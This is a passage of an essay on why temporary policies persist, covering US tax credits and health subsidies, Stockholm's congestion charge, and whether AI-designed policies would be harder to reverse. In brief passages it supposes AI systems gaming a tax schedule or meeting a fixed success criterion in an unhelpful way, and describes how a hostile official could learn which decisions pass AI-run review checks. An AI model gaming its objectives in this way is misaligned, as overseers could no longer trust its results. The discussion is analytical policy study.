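In March 2021, Congress raised the Child Tax Credit for one year, from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older children. Parents who earned too little to owe income tax could also receive the full amount. From July to December, the government paid half the credit in monthly instalments, which reached the families of about 60 million children.

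The House voted to extend the larger child tax credit for a year, but the Senate was evenly divided and one Democrat, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, refused to support the bill, so the increase lapsed. The share of children in poverty, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022, although the end of other pandemic aid contributed. Six monthly payments may have been too few for families to organise to defend the credit or to start treating the money as normal.

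The enhanced insurance subsidies lasted much longer. *Health subsidies expire, launching millions of Americans into 2026* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Congress increased the Affordable Care Act's marketplace subsidies in 2021 as temporary pandemic relief, then extended the increase to the end of 2025 in the same law that created the clean-energy credits. More than 20 million people received subsidies. Some low-income people paid no premium. People with incomes above four times the poverty line, who had previously received no subsidy, paid no more than 8.5 per cent of their income in premiums.

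In the autumn of 2025, Democrats refused to fund the government without an extension of the subsidies. The resulting shutdown lasted 43 days and ended without an extension. President Trump suggested a compromise but dropped it after conservatives objected. In December the Senate rejected both a Democratic bill to extend the subsidies for three years and a Republican plan to put money into health savings accounts instead. The Democratic bill received 51 votes to 48, nine short of the 60 it needed.

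Four House Republicans then defied their leaders and joined Democrats to force a vote, and the House passed an extension of the subsidies in January 2026. Simmons-Duffin (2026) reports in *As ACA enrollment drops, hopes for Congress to restore funding are fading* that by the middle of the month, talks in the Senate had slowed and the subsidies were not on Trump's list of health priorities.

A majority in each chamber had now voted to extend the subsidies, but they had still ended. If the subsidies had been permanent, either majority could have blocked their repeal. Some Republicans may have voted for the extension only because they expected it to fail, just as some voted to repeal the Affordable Care Act when they knew Obama would veto the bill. Even so, the subsidies would probably have survived if they had not had an end date.

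Before the subsidies expired, the health research organisation KFF estimated that the average recipient would pay 114 per cent more to keep the same insurance. Many people switched to cheaper plans. KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) reports that average premium payments rose by 58 per cent. Deductibles, which people must pay before their insurance covers most treatment, rose by 37 per cent, or more than 1,000 dollars.

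The number of people with paid-up insurance fell 13 per cent, from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026. Sign-ups, which included people who never paid, had fallen by only about 5 per cent. Pogue and Corlette's *Emerging State Data Paint a Bleak Picture of 2026 Marketplace Enrollment* also found that state enrolment dropped more sharply once premiums came due. The Trump administration credited the fall to its efforts against fraudulent enrolment. Fraud may explain some of it, but premiums rose steeply at the same time. KFF expected enrolment to keep falling, possibly to an average of 17.5 million by the end of the year.

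Congress had not restored the subsidies when those figures came out in June 2026, and Trump could veto any bill to bring them back.

The Affordable Care Act's original subsidies have no end date. They survived the 2017 repeal attempt and remained in force after 2025 for many of the people who lost the temporary enhanced subsidies. This is one of the closest available comparisons between a permanent and a temporary benefit, but it is imperfect because the original subsidies were older and removing them would have been more disruptive.

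The tax cuts survived largely because, when they were due to expire, Republicans wanted to keep all of them and Democrats wanted to keep most of them. The larger Child Tax Credit and the enhanced subsidies depended mainly on Democrats, who had no votes to spare in 2021 and were in the minority in 2025. Those benefits lapsed even though they also helped tens of millions of people, so the number of beneficiaries alone does not explain the different outcomes.

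Support can also change between renewals. Gersen's example is the independent counsel law, which provided for special investigations of senior officials. Congress passed it in 1978 for five years and reauthorised it several times. By the time it lapsed in 1999, independent counsels had investigated presidents of both parties, and neither party was keen to renew it.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

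In 2006 Stockholm tried out a charge on driving into and out of the inner city, switched it off and then let residents vote on whether to bring it back. The idea had been unpopular, according to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014). The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce road tolls. After the election, the national party needed the Greens' support to govern, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return. Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win. Eliasson thinks it was crucial that the referendum came after the trial.

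Stockholm's congestion charge trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, report that drivers paid 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed the boundary of the charging zone on a weekday between 6.30 and 18.30, up to 6 euros a day. Traffic across the boundary was 28 per cent lower in January than a year earlier, and 20 to 22 per cent lower from March to June. The city had hoped for a fall of 10 to 15 per cent, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. Congestion fell by 30 to 50 per cent.

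On 17 September, seven weeks after the trial ended, 53 per cent of voters in the city voted to bring the charge back. About half the surrounding municipalities held their own non-binding votes. With those votes included, a majority opposed the charge, but opinion in the municipalities that held votes was generally more hostile than in the county as a whole.

On the same day, the centre-right parties won power in Stockholm and nationally. They had opposed the charge, but all the national parties had promised to respect the city's vote. *The Stockholm congestion charging system* reports that the new government took a few weeks to decide how to interpret the results. The charge returned in August 2007. The government put the revenue towards a new bypass, as part of a transport programme worth about 10 billion euros. By 2013 no party wanted to abolish the charge, and its former opponents had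 agreed to increase it.

The charge was already off when people voted and would have stayed off if the government had done nothing, so inertia does not explain its survival. But the later transport programme made the charge harder to remove than it had been in September 2006, because politicians needed the revenue for roads and a metro extension.

Ending the trial did not fully reverse its effect on traffic, which stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level while the charge was off. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that some drivers had found alternatives they preferred, while others had made investments that were costly to undo, such as buying a motorcycle. *After the sunset* argues more generally that a temporary law can continue to affect behaviour after it expires.

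Edinburgh held its vote before introducing a charge, and a clear majority rejected it. Transport & Environment takes the contrast as proof that trials change people's minds. The contrast is some evidence for this, but the two cities also differed in their roads, politics and proposed charges.

### Did people learn from the trial or get used to the charge?

In six surveys, Stockholm residents said how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. Eliasson reports the share who would vote yes, leaving out those who didn't know.

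| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge in force | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge in force | 68% |

*The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, by Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, concluded that travel times improved enough for the public to notice, and that this was pivotal to the change in opinion about the charge. Eliasson's later paper, which had surveys up to 2011, casts doubt on this explanation. Belief that the charge reduced congestion rose only slightly in 2006 and had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010 and 2011, while support remained high.

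Support also more than tripled from its lowest point among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15 to 53 per cent.

Loss aversion could partly explain this. A driver who pays 2 euros a trip to save time worth 1.50 euros is 50 cents worse off each time. But once used to the faster journey, the driver may mind losing that time more than paying the 2 euros, and so want to keep the charge.

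But support also rose among people without a car, who neither paid the charge nor saved time driving. Eliasson prefers to explain the rise by how people form opinions about something unfamiliar. At first, many associated the charge with taxes, a broken promise or hostility to cars. After the referendum, it had democratic approval and was paying for roads, so people came to see it as an ordinary traffic measure. In the terms used earlier, this was an interpretive effect. Newspaper coverage probably helped, since the share of positive articles rose from 3 to 42 per cent once the trial began.

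The changes in support probably had more than one cause. The rise from 34 to 53 per cent came while people could see the traffic falling, and belief in the benefits increased somewhat, so learning may explain part of it. Habit is a poor explanation for the rise from 53 to 65 per cent between the surveys of April 2006 and December 2007, because the charge was off for a year in between. The referendum and the agreement between the parties seem more likely causes.

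Asking people why they changed their minds would not help much, because many don't remember doing so. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents both supported the charge and said they had become more positive that year. In 2007, only 13 per cent remembered becoming more positive in 2006. People also underestimated how much they had cut their own driving. Their answers implied they had made 5 to 10 per cent fewer trips across the boundary, when private trips had fallen by about 30 per cent.

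Each survey questioned different people. Following the same people would show whether support rose most among those who noticed an improvement. Comparing places where the policy worked with places where it failed would be even more useful. Suppose twenty cities try the same charge, and congestion falls in only ten. If support rises by 20 points in those ten and by 2 points in the others, people are responding to results. If it rises by 15 points in both groups, they are probably getting used to the charge.

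Researchers could also show the results to people in cities without a charge, who would have the same evidence but no existing charge to lose. Eliasson cites a comparison of Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, whose residents held similar views on most related questions but supported congestion charges much less. Only Stockholm's experience of the charge explained the difference. However, experience can inform people as well as form habits, and people in Stockholm had learned, for example, that life went on more or less as usual.

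Finally, researchers could question people again some time after a trial ends. Loss aversion should fade as people readjust to life without the policy, but what they learned about its effects should last longer. The seven weeks between the end of Stockholm's trial and the referendum were probably too short for this test.

The distinction matters most when a policy fails, because habit and loss aversion would protect a charge from repeal even if it didn't reduce traffic. The Stockholm vote doesn't show how people would have voted on a failed charge, because the charge there reduced traffic by more than expected.

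### Trials in Ontario and Mexico

The Canadian province of Ontario began a three-year trial of a basic income in 2017. It made payments to about 4,000 people with low incomes. A single person could receive up to roughly 17,000 Canadian dollars a year, less half of anything they earned. The Progressive Conservatives said during the 2018 election campaign that they would let the trial finish. They won in June, cancelled the trial at the end of July and stopped the payments in March 2019.

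Recipients protested and went to court, but they were few in a province of 14 million people, and the government could end the trial without a vote in the legislature. The trial was easy to reverse, but the government also cancelled the official evaluation, so nobody learned whether the policy worked. A small trial can avoid creating a powerful constituency, but a new government can then easily end it for reasons unrelated to its results.

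Mexico's Progresa programme had both an evaluation and many recipients. From 1997 it paid poor rural mothers if their children attended school and the family visited a clinic. Researchers studied 506 villages. The programme began in 1998 in 320 of them, chosen at random, and about a year and a half later in the other 186. Among other benefits, Progresa increased girls' enrolment in secondary school by more than 7 percentage points. Santiago Levy, the official who designed Progresa, wanted an independent evaluation partly to help the programme survive a change of government.

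In 2000 Vicente Fox won the presidency from the party that had held it for 71 years. He kept Progresa, renamed it Oportunidades and extended it to the cities. The programme already supported about 2.6 million families, so he would have had reason to keep it even without good results. Many people credit its favourable evaluation for its survival, but we can't separate the evaluation's effect from that of the large constituency in this case.

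President López Obrador's government ended Mexico's cash transfer programme, Prospera, in 2019, when it served more than six million families, and replaced it with a different system of scholarships.

### Cases chosen because of how they ended

These cases are well known partly because their outcomes were surprising or important, so the share that survived isn't a reliable estimate of how often such policies are renewed. But a single case can still disprove a general claim. The enhanced subsidies show that a benefit with more than 20 million recipients can end because Congress doesn't act, and Stockholm shows that voters can choose to bring back a policy that most of them had opposed.

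Governments also choose which policies get an end date, and they do so for different reasons. Suppose a legislature puts end dates on 100 laws only to lower their official cost, and later renews 90 of them. It passes another 100 as real trials and renews 30. Its overall renewal rate is 60 per cent, but a citizen who accepted one of the trials and relied on that figure would have thought renewal twice as likely as it was.

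A better study would list every law with an end date that a legislature passed over some period, and record the reason for the date, the results of any evaluation and what happened at expiry. Whether end dates keep policies reversible in practice depends on what happened to the policies with bad results, and none of these cases is one of them. Stockholm's charge beat its target, Progresa's evaluation was favourable and Ontario's evaluation never took place. Congress did not make renewal of the tax cuts, the larger Child Tax Credit or the enhanced subsidies depend on whether they had worked.

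## Would a policy designed by AI be easier or harder to reverse?

People designed every policy described so far. An AI system can contribute to a policy by choosing its rules or by applying rules that someone else chose. If a legislature adopts a tax schedule that an AI system proposed, the policy is AI-designed even if clerks collect the tax by hand. If a welfare agency uses software to apply rules that officials wrote about who must repay a benefit, people designed the policy and the software only administers it.

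Withdrawing an automated system doesn't necessarily end a policy, because an agency can switch off the software and keep applying the same rules. Governments have withdrawn many such systems, but they have much less experience with AI-designed policy, which so far exists mainly in simulations and games.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

Researchers at Salesforce, an American software company, built the best-known early AI system for designing a policy. *The AI Economist* (2020) explains that governments have few chances to experiment with real taxes, so the researchers used a simulated economy. A 2021 paper by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, with the same main title, describes the system in full.

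In the main simulation, workers gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. A planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket every simulated year and shares the revenue equally among the workers. A worker's satisfaction is *u* = (*C*^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*, where *C* is money after tax, *L* is the total work done, and η sets how quickly the value of extra money falls as *C* grows. With η at 0.5, for example, an extra 21 coins add 2 units of satisfaction for a worker who has 100 coins, but about 1 for a worker who has 400.

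The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn higher rewards. Workers try to increase their own satisfaction, while the planner tries to increase a measure of social welfare that the researchers chose. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, which makes the learning unstable. The researchers therefore let the workers practise under random tax rates before the planner began looking for good ones.

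Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax in a simple version of the economy, and the AI planner found nearly the same rates. In a more complex version with four workers, the planner's rates beat Saez's formula by 8 per cent on one measure of welfare and by 12 per cent on another, which combined equality and productivity, even though the workers learned to game the tax.

These gains are weak evidence about real taxes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ranking of tax schedules depends on the welfare measure and on people responding only in the ways the simulation allows. The simulated workers could move, trade and build, but they couldn't form an association or lobby the planner, so their economy had no interest groups to defend a tax schedule. Zheng and colleagues warned against applying their results to any real economy. In a follow-up, *Building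 a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the researchers declined to endorse their simulated policies for real policymaking.

Later researchers used language models as the planner. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model sets taxes for 100 simulated people, each with a different persona. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a planner that increased equality without much loss of productivity. Both systems are still test beds for ideas.

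### A redistribution rule that players voted for

Researchers at Google's AI company DeepMind tested an AI-designed rule on people in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received 10 or fewer. Each player chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

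Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. An equal split gives everyone 6.8. A rule that returns 1.6 coins for every coin contributed gives the richest player 8 and the others 6.4 each. A rule that divides the fund in proportion to the *fraction* of their coins each player contributed gives the richest player about 3.9 and the others about 7.8 each.

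To find a rule that people would prefer, the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players invested and voted. An AI system then tested rules on these virtual players and kept adjusting the rules to win more votes. The resulting rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

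New players tried the AI-designed rule for ten rounds and a rival rule for another ten, in varying order, and then voted on which to use in the final rounds. The AI-designed rule won 66 per cent of the votes against the equal split, 61 per cent against returns proportional to contributions and 54.5 per cent against the simple fraction rule. It also won 63 per cent against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote. But it had no clear advantage over the simple fraction rule when starting wealth was most unequal.

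Koster and colleagues described their AI method as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would still have to implement. They also warned that a system trained to win a majority could favour that majority at a minority's expense.

### How governments use AI to write policy

Most governments use AI for smaller tasks than designing policy. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and that New Zealand's law drafters have tested it on explanatory notes for bills. In both countries, people still decide what the laws should do.

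In early 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) described a ProPublica report that the US Department of Transportation wanted Google's Gemini model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel thought a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. If staff merely proofread such a draft, the model would have determined much of the policy's content as well as its wording. But a federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule for comment and justify the final version, and a court can strike it down as arbitrary. These usual procedures for adopting a rule do not include a trial of the policy.

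In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it at the sponsor's request. The sponsor had chosen the aim, and the subject was simple enough for any councillor to evaluate.

Researchers are also testing ways for AI systems to draft policy on citizens' behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. One version had an AI agent interview each participant and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The agent in *AI-Voyager* (2026) proposes services or policies that would serve a bill's aims, but must label each as a suggestion rather than existing law.

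As of late 2026, there appeared to be no documented case of a government adopting an AI-designed policy on a trial basis because citizens could not evaluate it. The following claims about how hard it would be to withdraw such a policy are therefore inferences.

### The argument for provisional adoption

The argument for a trial has three premises: citizens do not need to understand a policy if they can judge its results, a trial lets them judge those results, and they can then withdraw the policy if the results are bad.

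People often judge things they don't understand, as when a patient can tell whether a painkiller works without knowing chemistry. DeepMind's players learned how each rule worked by playing under it. But citizens must still decide which results count. Suppose one tax schedule scores 0.6 for equality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and produces output of 100, while another scores 0.5 and produces 115. A planner that maximises the product of the two would select the first schedule, by 60 to 57.5, but a planner that maximises output would select the second. Citizens can have a view on the choice between these goals without following the calculations, as long as they know that someone made it.

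The public must also connect the results to the policy. Taxpayers can't feel a tax schedule's effect on national income the way a patient feels pain stop. Suppose a new schedule raises annual growth by 1 percentage point, while growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over a two-year trial, average growth would still vary by about 2 points, twice the size of the effect. Without a comparison group, it would take about 36 years to reduce that variation to half a point. The effect of Stockholm's congestion charge was easier for residents to notice because it cut traffic by about a fifth within weeks.

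A trial can also produce different results from a permanent policy. Coate and Morris's model implies that firms may not invest in adapting to a policy they expect to end, so a good policy may look worse during a trial than it would if it were permanent. Even if support rises during the trial, it may be hard to tell whether people have learned that the policy works or have grown used to it.

Feedback theory most seriously challenges the claim that citizens can withdraw the policy, because the recipients of a failed scheme may still be able to block its repeal. That problem doesn't depend on whether people or an AI designed the policy.

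DeepMind's experiment avoided nearly all these problems because its trial was simple. Players saw their payments after every round and tried both rules for the same length of time, and neither rule was the default when they voted. The game took less than half an hour, so nobody had time to build a business around a rule, and nobody outside the group had an interest in the result. The experiment is good evidence that people can choose between rules after experiencing both, but it didn't test whether they could get rid of a rule once other people depended on it.

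### What might make reversal harder

Recipients don't have to understand a policy's design to defend it. Suppose an AI system uses a formula with 200 facts about soil, slope and rainfall to set the farm payments described in earlier sections. A farmer who can't explain the formula can still see the 2,500 dollars in the bank. There is good evidence from human-designed programmes that people defend benefits they can see, and that seems unlikely to change because an AI wrote the formula. Opponents who want to show that the scheme doesn't prevent floods have a harder job, because they must explain what the formula does.

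People may also be unable to identify which part of a policy failed. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to search for packages of measures against harms from AI in the media. It had 31 possible measures for political manipulation alone, which can form more than two billion packages. If a government adopted a package of ten and the harm continued, any of 1,023 combinations of one or more measures could be at fault. Supporters could always propose changing one more measure instead of abandoning the package.

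People also write tax codes that nobody fully understands, and a policy designed by AI doesn't have to be opaque. DeepMind deliberately gave its system no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could draw the final rule as a simple chart. How hard a policy is to criticise therefore depends partly on which designs its sponsors will accept.

An agency that leaves policy design to AI may lose the staff who could write a replacement. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *Адміністрація Трампа планує залучити ШІ до написання урядових документів*, cites the technology site Engadget as reporting that the Department of Transportation has lost more than 4,000 employees, including over 100 lawyers, since President Trump's second term began. Those employees left for reasons other than AI, so the losses don't show that AI weakens an agency. But a department that has lost so many staff would find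 it hard to rewrite a failed rule without the model, even if it could still repeal it.

A company that supplies the AI system would have its own reason to defend the policy. Earlier cases show that private providers can gain influence when a government depends on them, but the strength of this effect would vary with the contract. A company that earned a yearly fee for updating a tax schedule would lose much more from repeal than one that had sold the government a finished schedule.

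The most distinctive risk comes from what the system is designed to maximise. DeepMind's system was designed to win votes, and Barnett and colleagues' algorithm could give weight to the public's ratings of each measure. Even its measure of harm reduction came from a language model that imitated people's perceptions, and did not record whether any harm had fallen. Suppose a system must choose between a farm payment worth 2,500 dollars to each of 40,000 farmers and flood protection worth 15 dollars to each of 10 million residents. Flood protection is worth 150 million dollars in total and the farm payment 100 million. But a system designed to maximise a policy's chance of surviving a review may choose the farm payment, because the farmers are more likely to organise. The system could therefore create a constituency even if nobody had told it to favour farmers.

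Politicians already try to design policies that win defenders, as the Inflation Reduction Act's supporters did, but they don't always succeed. An AI system might design such policies more precisely. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems predict whether a policy will pass, which groups it will affect and whether it will help or harm them. Analysts could use such predictions to protect people whom a policy would harm, or to find supporters who would keep a bad policy in place. *LLM Economist* warns that its simulator could help someone craft policies that favour select groups.

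People who know how to instruct an AI agent may also gain influence over the policy's design. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that the final budget was closer to the preferences of simulated people who told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating preferences as numbers also helped. These were simulations, so they don't show that organised interests would gain more influence than other citizens. But an association that could test its instructions many times would probably have an advantage over someone who used the system once.

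By the time the policy is reviewed, the model that designed it may no longer be available. Officials could still measure the policy's effects and repeal it, but they might not be able to find out what the model would have recommended under different assumptions, and a newer model might answer differently. In Anthis and colleagues' simulations, agents based on some models had more influence on the budget than agents based on others. If officials asked a newer model to redesign the policy, they couldn't be sure how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from the new model.

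### What might make reversal easier

AI-designed policy could also have unusually weak defenders. A system that makes thousands of small adjustments to a tax schedule may leave many people slightly better off without any of them noticing, and perhaps no politician will want to take credit for a design they can't explain. The clean-energy credits show that a policy can lose protection when voters don't connect its benefits to the people who made it. This seems more likely with complicated regulations and tax changes than with simple benefits like a large monthly payment, which people would easily notice whoever designed it.

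Opponents might find an AI-designed policy easier to attack because many people distrust AI. Anthis and colleagues found that most participants preferred to take part in the budget discussion themselves, but liked being represented by an agent more than giving their views to a single AI system. They estimated that, compared with the single system, an agent raised average satisfaction about 70% as much as direct participation did. The study measured what people thought of the process, and nobody had yet lived under the budget. Distrust might fade with experience, as opposition to Stockholm's charge did. It could also make an AI-designed policy easier to reverse even when the policy works.

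Cheaper evaluation would be more useful. Stokel-Walker reports that a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. The government says this cost 240 pounds and also required 22 hours of expert checking. A similar tool could help reviewers find complaints about a trial policy, though it wouldn't by itself establish what caused them.

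AI systems could also help reviewers find an alternative. A government is more likely to replace a policy if it has a workable alternative, and the 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act failed partly because its supporters lacked one. But supporters of the existing policy could use the same tools to keep proposing small repairs. Simulations that compare the existing policy with alternatives may be unreliable. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that simulated people with generative AI, 15 of which judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour seemed plausible.

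An AI-designed benefit that paid people large, regular sums would probably be about as hard to withdraw as a similar benefit designed by people. It would probably be somewhat harder to replace if the agency had lost its own experts. An AI-designed regulation with small, scattered benefits might be easier to end. These judgements rest mainly on what the policy gives people, because the evidence for that effect is much better than the evidence for any effect of AI design.

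### Cancelled government algorithms

The closest evidence comes from software that governments used to administer policies and later withdrew. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand et al., 2022), from the Data Justice Lab research group, identified 61 automated decision systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 31 were in use, 9 had completed a pilot or test and 3 were still in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that seem to have come before any use.

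In half of the 61 cases, a government agency's doubts about effectiveness contributed to the decision to stop the system. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed in 26 cases, critical press coverage in 24 and legal action in 19. Many cases had several causes. The number of agencies that acted on doubts about effectiveness is encouraging for the idea of a trial. But the survey covers only systems that were stopped, so we can't use it to estimate what share of failed systems survived or how many pilots led to permanent use.

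The researchers studied some cases more closely. The table gives five of them, with the approximate years from start to cancellation.

| System | Purpose | Years | What contributed to its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Detecting unemployment benefit fraud | 2013–2015 | Legal challenges |
| Robodebt, Australia | Recovering supposed welfare overpayments | 2016–2019 | Legal challenges |
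| SyRI, Netherlands | Detecting possible benefit fraud | 2014–2020 | A court ruling on human rights |
| PRECOBS, Baden-Württemberg | Predicting crime | 2015–2019 | An independent evaluation |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Predicting crime | 2009–2020 | Public criticism and an official review |

The case studies give dates for twelve systems, which were cancelled between one and eleven years after they started, with a median of four years. Some of that time was spent on development or testing, so not every system affected people for the whole period.

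Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian system that compared welfare payments with yearly tax records. It often divided a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost their job and properly claimed benefits for the rest. The system would count them as earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, including while they were on benefits. The government then left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Redden and colleagues write that the government kept the system for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges that made the harm clear.

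The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from different government bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. A coalition that included civil liberties groups sued the government, and in 2020 the court ruled that the system violated human rights. The ruling ended SyRI, but it concerned rights rather than how well the system found fraud.

These systems are a poor test of whether beneficiaries can entrench a policy, because most of them burdened the people they affected. Under Robodebt, the government demanded money from welfare recipients, and any gain went to the public budget. Recipients had a strong reason to want it ended, and few people outside government had a personal reason to defend it. The farm scheme, by contrast, gave a few people large gains and imposed small costs on everyone else. If Robodebt had mistakenly paid each recipient 2,000 dollars,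 ministers would probably have faced protests when they tried to stop it.

The years of delay suggest that an agency can keep a harmful system going without a large group of recipients to defend it. Agencies may have wanted the expected savings or been reluctant to admit a mistake, and many of the people harmed had little political influence. The involvement of private companies sometimes helped end a system. Concerns about procurement or ownership contributed to six cancellations, and in three cases a company stopped offering its product.

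### What a later government inherits

Even if a government withdraws a policy, the next government may inherit the AI-run procedures that administered it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could become dangerous. To use AI in official decisions, an agency needs stable rules for which decisions pass a legal check and which need further review. These rules help honest overseers spot abuse, but a new government with bad intentions can also learn from them which decisions will pass.

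Suppose each attempt to make a harmful change has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing review and lasting long enough to matter. An official who makes 20 attempts at each of 50 decision points makes 1,000 attempts and has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 10 decision points, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Expanding the AI-run procedures therefore gives a hostile successor more opportunities, even if each check is very reliable.

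In Peterson's model, standardising the checks makes open abuse easier to detect but hidden abuse easier to repeat. If open abuse has a chance *a* of succeeding and hidden abuse an independent chance *b*, the total risk that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If early standardisation cuts *a* from 30 to 10 per cent and raises *b* from 5 to 10 per cent, the total risk falls from about 34 to 19 per cent. If further standardisation then cuts *a* only to 8 per cent but raises *b* to 20 per cent, the total risk rises to about 26 per cent.

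Peterson also finds that a temporary crisis could leave lasting changes. A government short of money might quickly expand AI-run procedures, and a later democratic government might undo only part of that expansion because rebuilding the rest of what it replaced would cost too much. This cost could entrench the procedures even if nobody lobbied for them, much as the double payment obstructs pension reform.

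Peterson's paper has no data on how often this happens, and its results depend on assumptions about how successors search for weaknesses. The paper is also more about AI administering policies than designing them. The risk would be small if ordinary officials applied a tax schedule designed by AI, but it could be large if AI administered a human-designed benefit across a whole government. Peterson expects the danger to be smaller where AI only gives advice or where a separate body controls the review.

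## What could keep a trial policy reversible, and what would it cost?

A government that wants to be able to withdraw a policy has to prepare before the first payment goes out, while the people who will later defend the policy are still unorganised. Several safeguards could help, each by countering a particular cause of entrenchment, but each either costs money or limits what the trial can reveal. Applying the evidence for these safeguards to AI-designed policy is still an inference.

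### An invented trial of a rent subsidy

A hypothetical region pays 40,000 low-income households a flat housing allowance of $200 a month. An AI system proposes a formula that would base each payment on income, rent and the number of empty homes nearby, and raise the average payment to $300. Legislators can't tell whether the formula will work, so they adopt it for all 40,000 households and promise to review it after three years.

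At the start, the average rent is 1,000 dollars, and the tenant pays 800 after the old allowance. Landlords gradually raise rents because they know tenants have more money. By month 36, the average rent is 1,080 dollars, and the tenant pays 780 after the new subsidy. The region spends an extra 48 million dollars a year, of which landlords receive 38.4 million.

If the region now restored the old allowance, the tenant would pay 880 dollars a month until rents fell. The policy has made this household only 20 dollars a month better off, but ending it would cost the household 100. Tenants therefore have a good reason to defend the subsidy even though it has helped them little.

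| Month | Tenants | Landlords | Agency | Vendor of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Keep nearly all of the extra 100 dollars | Have renewed few leases | Still has the old system and its staff | Earns 3 million dollars a year |
| 18 | Keep 50 dollars; 3,000 households have moved to dearer homes | Have spent 20 million dollars on renovations | Has reassigned half the old system's staff | Is the only one who can adjust the formula |
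| 36 | Keep 20 dollars; 8,000 households have moved | Have spent 60 million dollars on renovations | Would need a year to restore the old system | Wants a new contract |

At month 6 the region could easily withdraw the subsidy, but nobody knows yet that it will fail, because most landlords have not had a chance to raise the rent. By month 36 the failure is clear, but tenants, landlords, the agency and the vendor all stand to lose something if the subsidy ends.

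### An end date and a definition of failure

Automatic expiry counters veto points, because a policy's supporters must win a vote to renew it instead of blocking a repeal. The enhanced American health insurance subsidies, for example, ended through expiry in 2025. But sponsors can use an end date to entrench a law. Levinson and Sachs cite Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's argument that Republicans designed the Bush tax cuts to create political pressure to extend them.

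An end date is more credible if what follows it is tolerable. If all payments stopped at month 36, tenants' bills would rise by 300 dollars overnight, and the legislature would almost certainly grant an extension. If tenants instead returned automatically to the old allowance, their bills would rise by 100 dollars. Even then, the legislature could delete the end date by an ordinary vote, because the rule that one legislature can't bind its successors lets them repeal the safeguards as well as the subsidy. Another drawback is that expiry would end a successful subsidy if its supporters couldn't win a vote to renew it.

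Setting success criteria in advance makes it harder for people who depend on a policy to redefine success later. For example, the law could count the subsidy as a success only if tenants keep at least 60 of the extra 100 dollars. If they kept less, the subsidy would fail its review even if most tenants liked it. There is little evidence on whether politicians would respect such a rule. Stockholm's congestion charge beat its target, so the city never had to act on a failure.

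A fixed criterion can also miss unexpected benefits, such as children changing schools less often. And an AI system given the criterion might meet it in an unhelpful way, such as by directing the subsidy to tenants with long leases, whose rents couldn't rise until after the review. The legislature would need to check some results that the system wasn't designed to improve.

### Who joins the trial, and when

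Limiting enrolment keeps the constituency small and provides a comparison group. The region could start the subsidy in half its towns, chosen at random, and leave the rest on the old allowance, much as Mexico did with villages in Progresa. If the other towns joined after 18 months, the comparison would end when landlords had taken only half of the extra money. Making those towns wait for the review would leave 20,000 poor households without the extra payment for three years, a serious loss if the subsidy worked.

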